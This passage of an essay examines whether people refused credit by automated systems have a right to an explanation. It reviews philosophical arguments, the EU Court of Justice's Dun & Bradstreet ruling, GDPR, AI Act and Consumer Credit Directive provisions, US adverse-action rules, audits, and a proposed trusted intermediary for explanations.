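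Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to have a specific decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power needs publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They conclude that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. For instance, testing a bank's model directly is a better way to detect discrimination than reading the letters the bank sends to explain its decisions.

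Karlan and Kugelberg also object that people demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. Doctors, for example, prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because it works in trials, although nobody fully understands how.

They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. This conclusion seems hasty. Most people who receive a court judgment have no grounds for appeal, but they all need to know the reasons to find out whether they do. Sally likewise can't tell whether hers is one of the rare cases until she sees an explanation.

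Others doubt that current technology could satisfy such a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability often fails to meet the conditions for being a moral requirement, let alone a legal one.

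Some proposed duties are weaker than those a right to an explanation would imply. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a duty to make algorithms explicable that gives way to weightier considerations, such as a more accurate diagnosis, an emergency or somebody's privacy. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. On their view, the company mainly owes Sally proper consideration of her application, which a letter sent after the decision cannot provide.

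Doing business with people may itself create a duty to explain. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base the right on trust and informed consent. People who give a company their data can't foresee all the ways the company will use it, so their consent is incomplete. They trust the company to use the data acceptably, and Kim and Routledge think this gives them a claim to an explanation afterwards. If so, being a business doesn't exempt a company from the duty.

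The case for some duty to explain seems strong where people can't avoid the decision and a mistake would seriously harm them, and weak for film recommendations. But even a company that owes no explanation has to be honest if it gives one. A shopkeeper doesn't have to give strangers directions, but if he does, he shouldn't send them the long way round, past his brother's café, while letting them think it is the quickest route.

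### Motive, selection and content

Money can affect Sally's letter in three ways. If the company sends the Python explanation it would have chosen anyway, money affects only its motive for writing. If it recommends the MBA because business schools pay more, money affects which explanation it selects. If it tells her to take a German course she doesn't need, money affects the content.

As an objection to the motive, the respect argument shows only that the company deserves no credit. Its stronger form, about using people as mere means, applies to selection that works only while the recipient doesn't know about it, and to content that deceives her. The incentive argument is about selection and, to a lesser extent, padding. On this argument, the motive is a useful warning sign because outsiders can find out who pays a company much more easily than how it chose its explanations.

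Under the commodification argument, a commercial motive is objectionable because of its effect on a whole society's attitudes, but there is little evidence of that effect. The argument is more convincing about companies that leave out their own biases, keep a system obscure, or charge for what they already owe. Under the legitimacy argument, an explanation is objectionable when its content is inadequate, whoever pays for it. A public agency that sends a kind but vague letter out of genuine concern fails this test, while a bank that makes money by publishing its rules and the reasons for them could pass.

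## When explanations serve the people who receive them

Whatever a bank's motives, a refused applicant can ask whether its explanation is any use to her. The arguments and experiments so far suggest that a useful explanation meets five conditions:

- It answers the question she actually has.
- She can check at least part of it.
- It helps her contest the decision or get a better one next time.
- It could have lowered her trust in the bank.
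- Someone other than the bank can examine how the bank chose it.

Not every decision deserves this much effort. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit-card company that explains to customers why it didn't flag their transactions as fraud. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend $1 million a day on explanations nobody wants. A refused loan matters much more to the applicant.

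### Her question, and what she can check

Martens and colleagues point out that "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "Why am I not creditworthy?" A model might count a prepaid phone against an applicant because people with prepaid phones default more often. If she switches to a monthly contract, the model may approve her even though she is no better able to repay.

She may instead want to know whether the bank got its facts right. Suppose it has recorded two missed payments that belong to someone with a similar name. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She might then spend years trying to earn more, when a phone call would have solved the problem. A list of the facts the bank used would have shown her the mistake. She can also check that list more easily than any other part of an explanation, because she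 knows her own payments but can't see the model.

If the bank gave her a web page where she could change the facts and see the new decision, she could choose her own counterfactuals and check the model's behaviour too. Banks might object that this reveals too much. Martens and colleagues describe a company that tells customers it flags round amounts, such as exactly $500, after which fraudsters avoid them. The objection is weaker for loans, because a borrower who learns that debt counts against her and pays it off has usually become a safer customer. Applicants who lie about their income are a bigger risk, but the bank can ask them for payslips. It could also limit the number of tries to make the model harder for competitors to copy.

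### What recourse takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that advice of this kind helps people only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

Telling a refused applicant that she needed "£15,000 more income" assumes that this change in the model's inputs corresponds to something she can do. It could mean a promotion, a second job or a new employer. If she changes employer, her time in the job drops from two years to zero, and the model may refuse her again despite her higher income.

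An algorithm that looks for the smallest change has to compare changes of different kinds. It can do this by dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies among applicants. Suppose incomes typically vary by £15,000 and card debts by £2,000. A raise of £15,000 counts as one unit and paying off £4,000 of debt counts as two, so the algorithm recommends the raise. But an applicant who earns £30,000 could probably pay off £4,000 in a couple of years, and may never get a raise of half her salary. Data about other applicants can't establish which change is easier for her. The change may also affect the rest of her life, for instance if she sells her car to clear the debt and then can't get to work.

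The advice can fail even if she follows it. Some models don't consistently favour higher incomes, so one might approve her at £45,000 and refuse her at £52,000. The bank may also approve her at an interest rate she can't afford, or it may have replaced the model by the time she has followed the advice.

The bank could take on that risk by promising the loan to anyone who meets the stated condition within, say, a year, provided nothing else has got worse. The applicant would then have a commitment instead of a description of a model that may no longer be in use. But a cautious bank might set a harder target than its current model requires.

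Barocas and colleagues describe a paradox about autonomy. To recommend something an applicant can realistically do, a bank would need to know about her family, health and career prospects. Asking would be intrusive, but if the bank doesn't ask, it has to guess what is best for her.

Good advice about recourse can also make a decision harder to contest. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that rejects a 55-year-old but would have approved the same person at 50. A tool designed to recommend practical steps would leave out age, because nobody can become younger, and suggest cancelling some credit cards. That advice may be sensible, but it hides possible age discrimination. An applicant therefore needs to know which unchangeable facts counted against her, as well as what she can change.

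### Room for bad news

If any letter the bank might send would reassure a rejected applicant, the one she receives is no evidence that the bank's model is sound. She can't tell from one letter whether this is the case, but a regulator could test it by showing people the bank's explanations for 50 sound refusals and 50 that contain a deliberate mistake, such as a debt counted twice. If readers object to 30 of the faulty refusals and 5 of the sound ones, the explanations are helping them catch mistakes. If they object to 5 of each, the explanations may soothe readers but aren't helping them catch mistakes.

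The bank could open its choices to inspection by keeping every explanation it generates, along with its rule for choosing which ones to send. Suppose postcodes appear in 40% of the explanations it generated but 2% of the ones it sent. An applicant couldn't discover this from her own letter, but an inspector could see the difference and ask the bank to explain it, though the reason may be innocent.

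### Testing or justifying instead of explaining

Some philosophers think this effort would be better spent elsewhere. Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that after-the-fact explanations of a model's outputs have no ethical value. He distinguishes outputs people can verify from ones they can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can verify this with a biopsy, and learning which edge pattern led to the classification gives her no more control over the diagnosis.

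Nobody can verify in this way that an applicant deserved to be refused. Robbins agrees that the bank's staff would need to know which facts the model used before they could endorse its decision, but he doubts that explanation methods can tell them. He compares these methods to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to it. An explanation might not mention race even though the model relies on a combination of facts that stands in for race. People use complex models because they find patterns that people miss.

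Robbins is right that a reassuring explanation can't rule out discrimination, but he is mainly concerned with people who use a system and have to answer for its outputs. A refused applicant can benefit from knowing that she would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt, however the model reached its decision. The bank can verify this by running the model again with the lower figure. Robbins also exempts readable models from his argument and recommends them wherever people need to understand a decision, so he isn't against giving applicants reasons.

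Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, a system's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Relying on tested accuracy works well where doctors eventually learn the correct diagnosis, but a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 95% of them repay, its model looks good whether 30% or 90% of the other 300 would have repaid. The bank could estimate that share by lending to 30 of them chosen at random. If 27 repaid, it would have strong evidence that the model was too strict, but the test wouldn't reveal a mistake in an individual applicant's file.

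Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, want people to get justifications instead of explanations. They distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that make an act right. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has an infection. That reason explains his behaviour but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. In their view, methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide the first kind of reason but don't, while people affected by a decision mostly need the second kind.

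They compare this to an appeal, where the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't investigate what actually led her to the decision. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain. People similarly trust paracetamol because of the trials and institutions behind medicines, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

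A justification would tell the refused applicant things that most explanations omit, such as why her time in the job should count at all. But it may have little to do with her case. A bank can easily justify refusing people whose income is too low for the loan they want, even if its model refused her because of her postcode. An appeal court reviews a trial judge's ruling on the reasons the judge gave and the record of the case. The bank's justification faces no similar check, so someone must first establish what the model responded to.

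One of Babic and colleagues' own examples supports this. They imagine a simple algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. But without an explanation of the algorithm, or a lucky test, nobody would have known that it penalized these drivers.

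Martens and colleagues take a more moderate position that seems closer to the truth. They call explanations vital but warn people to "beware" of them, because bad ones do harm. A judge may reject a plea deal because an explanation lists alarming features, even though the model rated the defendant low-risk. A credit officer may see SHAP scores for 20 features, fail to understand them, and ignore a model that would have improved her decisions. At present, recipients must judge the quality of explanations themselves. Martens and colleagues favour requiring developers to tell regulators in advance how their explanations could mislead or harm people.

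### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't legally binding by itself. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) recounts the resulting dispute. Goodman and Flaxman suggested that the regulation created a right to explanation, but Edwards and Veale warned of the "illusion of a legal right". As late as 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no general right to explanation.

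The EU's highest court addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman (CK in the judgment) a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by a company now part of Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, and the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

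CK won in October 2019. The Austrian court found that the company hadn't told her enough to understand her score. The company had said, for example, that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting". But it sent her nothing more after the ruling. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, and CK sued again.

The information CK did receive was also suspicious, because it included a score that indicated very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. The Viennese court pointed out that if people couldn't verify such information, companies could give them false information. Its expert thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check hers against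 them. The court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision came about. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the score she received differed from the one the operator used, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

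The Court ruled that a company can't simply refuse to disclose information because it contains trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally justify refusing a request was therefore incompatible with EU law.

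The ruling does well on two of the five conditions. The Court said the main purpose of the right is to let people give their side and contest the decision, and the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. But CK has no right to everything she would need to check the explanation herself. And although the Court endorsed something like counterfactuals, it didn't say which of the many possible ones a company should choose. CK also had to wait more than five years after winning in Austria for this answer, which shows how much persistence the right can require.

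### Which rights a borrower has now

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The applicant still has to know or suspect that the lender relied on the score in this way. The current version of *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) observes that people usually want an explanation to find out how an AI system affected them, but need some evidence of its effect before they can claim one.

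Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. People can ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the AI Act and the GDPR, concludes that Article 86 adds to the GDPR's protections. But according to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* on the website of Austria's social ministry, Article 86 doesn't specify what information companies must provide.

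Under the Act as passed, Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. The timing may make little difference to borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that other EU law already provides it for credit.

He means Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. On paper, this is the most useful European right for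 someone in her position, but it is too new for anyone to know how courts will interpret it.

A German court has already been more specific about the GDPR. According to Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each fact carried and what the score would have been without it. This leaves the bureau much less choice about what to explain, but the answers can mislead. Suppose a model deducts a single 40 points from anyone who has missed a payment, has high debts, or both. An applicant with both problems would learn that removing either one alone would not change her score, even though together they lower it by 40 points.

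### Principal reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The rules that implement it require lenders to state the specific principal reasons, whether or not a computer made the decision. A lender may not just say that the applicant's score was too low, and it may not leave out a principal reason because the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

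But the official commentary on these rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and doesn't require a lender to say how a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough. The lender can also choose its method of selecting reasons. The commentary approves of comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, and also of comparing her with all applicants. These invented scores show how much the choice can matter:

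| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Gap by first method | Gap by second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | 60 | 15 | 20 |
| Card debt | 30 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Time in job | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 25 |

The first method ranks her card debt as her main problem, while the second ranks her time in the job first and her debt last. If the lender gives only two reasons, the second method leaves out her debt, which may be the problem she can do most about. Both letters would be lawful. Barocas and colleagues compare such notices with counterfactual explanations because both highlight a few facts and withhold the rest.

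### Complying without helping

Before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted explanations of how much each factor counts in general. A borrower who learns that income makes up 50% of the decision on average may not realise that her credit history decided her own case. Górski thinks explanations of this sort can create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but people gain nothing. In research Górski cites, even lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that explanation software had highlighted as important.

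He wants lenders to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument that both the borrower and a supervisor can follow. This resembles Babic and colleagues' proposal and carries the same risk that the argument may not match what the model did. Letting a supervisor examine the argument reduces that risk, provided the supervisor can also test the model.

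Companies could also comply better for some people than for others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model writes shorter, vaguer or more negative explanations for applicants from minority groups. The company might appear to have met its obligations because every applicant would still receive an explanation. The paper bases these obligations on Article 13 of the AI Act, but that article concerns what developers must tell the companies that use their systems. The same disparity could still arise in explanations under the Consumer Credit Directive.

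Because many people will never ask for an explanation, BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for guidelines under which companies explain high-risk decisions without being asked. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, also wants people to have a clear way to make an official complaint when an explanation is unsatisfactory. That would have helped CK, who for years faced a company that could lose in court and still send her nothing new.

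### Audits

An auditor with access to the bank's model can find things that no single applicant could. She could submit 200 pairs of applications, with the two in each pair identical except for the postcode. If the model approves one application and refuses the other in 30 of the pairs, the postcode affects its decisions. She could then generate the bank's explanations for those 30 refusals. If only one mentions the postcode, the bank's method of explaining hides something important, whether or not anyone intended it to.

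Some audits don't require access to the model. An auditor can look for the disparities described in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* with only a large collection of explanations and some information about who received them. This makes it harder for a company to use trade secrets as an excuse for refusing an audit.

But a legal duty to commission audits may achieve little by itself. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools play a large enough part in hiring to be covered, so the other 373 may not have been breaking it. An auditing rule for lenders would work better if it applied to every model that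 influences a refusal.

### Taking the explanation out of the bank's hands

Bauer and colleagues propose a more radical remedy in their paper, which the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt published in December 2025. Lenders and credit bureaus would deposit their models, training data and documentation with a trusted intermediary. A refused applicant could ask the intermediary for a report on which facts counted most and what would have changed the result. The report would also include a warning that it is only an approximation, and an estimate of how likely her score would be to change if she acted on it. Regulators would receive reports on each model as a whole, including how well it works for different groups, without seeing the code.

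The proposal responds to a weakness in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which leaves courts and data protection authorities to decide what counts as a sufficient explanation, even though they often lack the expertise. Bauer and colleagues add that people in Germany can enforce the right only in civil courts, which can't examine a company's secrets without showing them to the other side. They report that SCHUFA has adapted by using only two well-established types of model. It gives consumers simplified explanations in an app and shows the full details only to data protection authorities.

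They suggest treating explanations as a public good. Economists use this term for things like street lighting, which benefit many people at once but nobody has much reason to pay for alone. An explanation given to one loan applicant can also help future applicants, including those who never ask for a report, because they benefit from reliable knowledge of how a lender treats people.

An intermediary with no stake in the answer would also make explanations better evidence. A sensible explanation is weaker evidence if the bank picked it from several. An intermediary could avoid this problem by choosing according to a published rule or by sending all the explanations. It would still have to decide on the rule, because it would rely on methods such as SHAP and counterfactuals, which can give many different answers, but applicants and banks could both argue about the rule in public.

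Who runs the intermediary matters. A public agency could compel lenders to cooperate, but might be slow and struggle to hire experts. A private company might work faster, but if lenders paid for its reports, it would be tempted to please them, like an auditor that depends on the companies it audits. Bauer and colleagues suggest official oversight and requiring lenders to change providers regularly. A levy on all lenders, paid to a body they couldn't choose or dismiss, might reduce the temptation further.

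There are legal obstacles too. Under EU law, a company that only processes data for a bank has to follow the bank's instructions, so it couldn't be independent. If it shared legal responsibility for the data, it would have much heavier duties. The company would also hold many lenders' models and borrowers' records in one place, making it an attractive target for hackers. Bauer and colleagues recommend starting with a few lenders and measuring how quickly reports arrive and how often they help resolve disputes.

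The bank would still have to explain its decisions itself. Bauer and colleagues warn that this creates a legal risk for banks, because an applicant could claim damages if the bank's explanation differed from the intermediary's. For CK, this would be one of the scheme's main attractions. She realised that something was wrong with her explanation only because it contradicted the decision. With two independent explanations to compare, other applicants would have a better chance of noticing when one was wrong.
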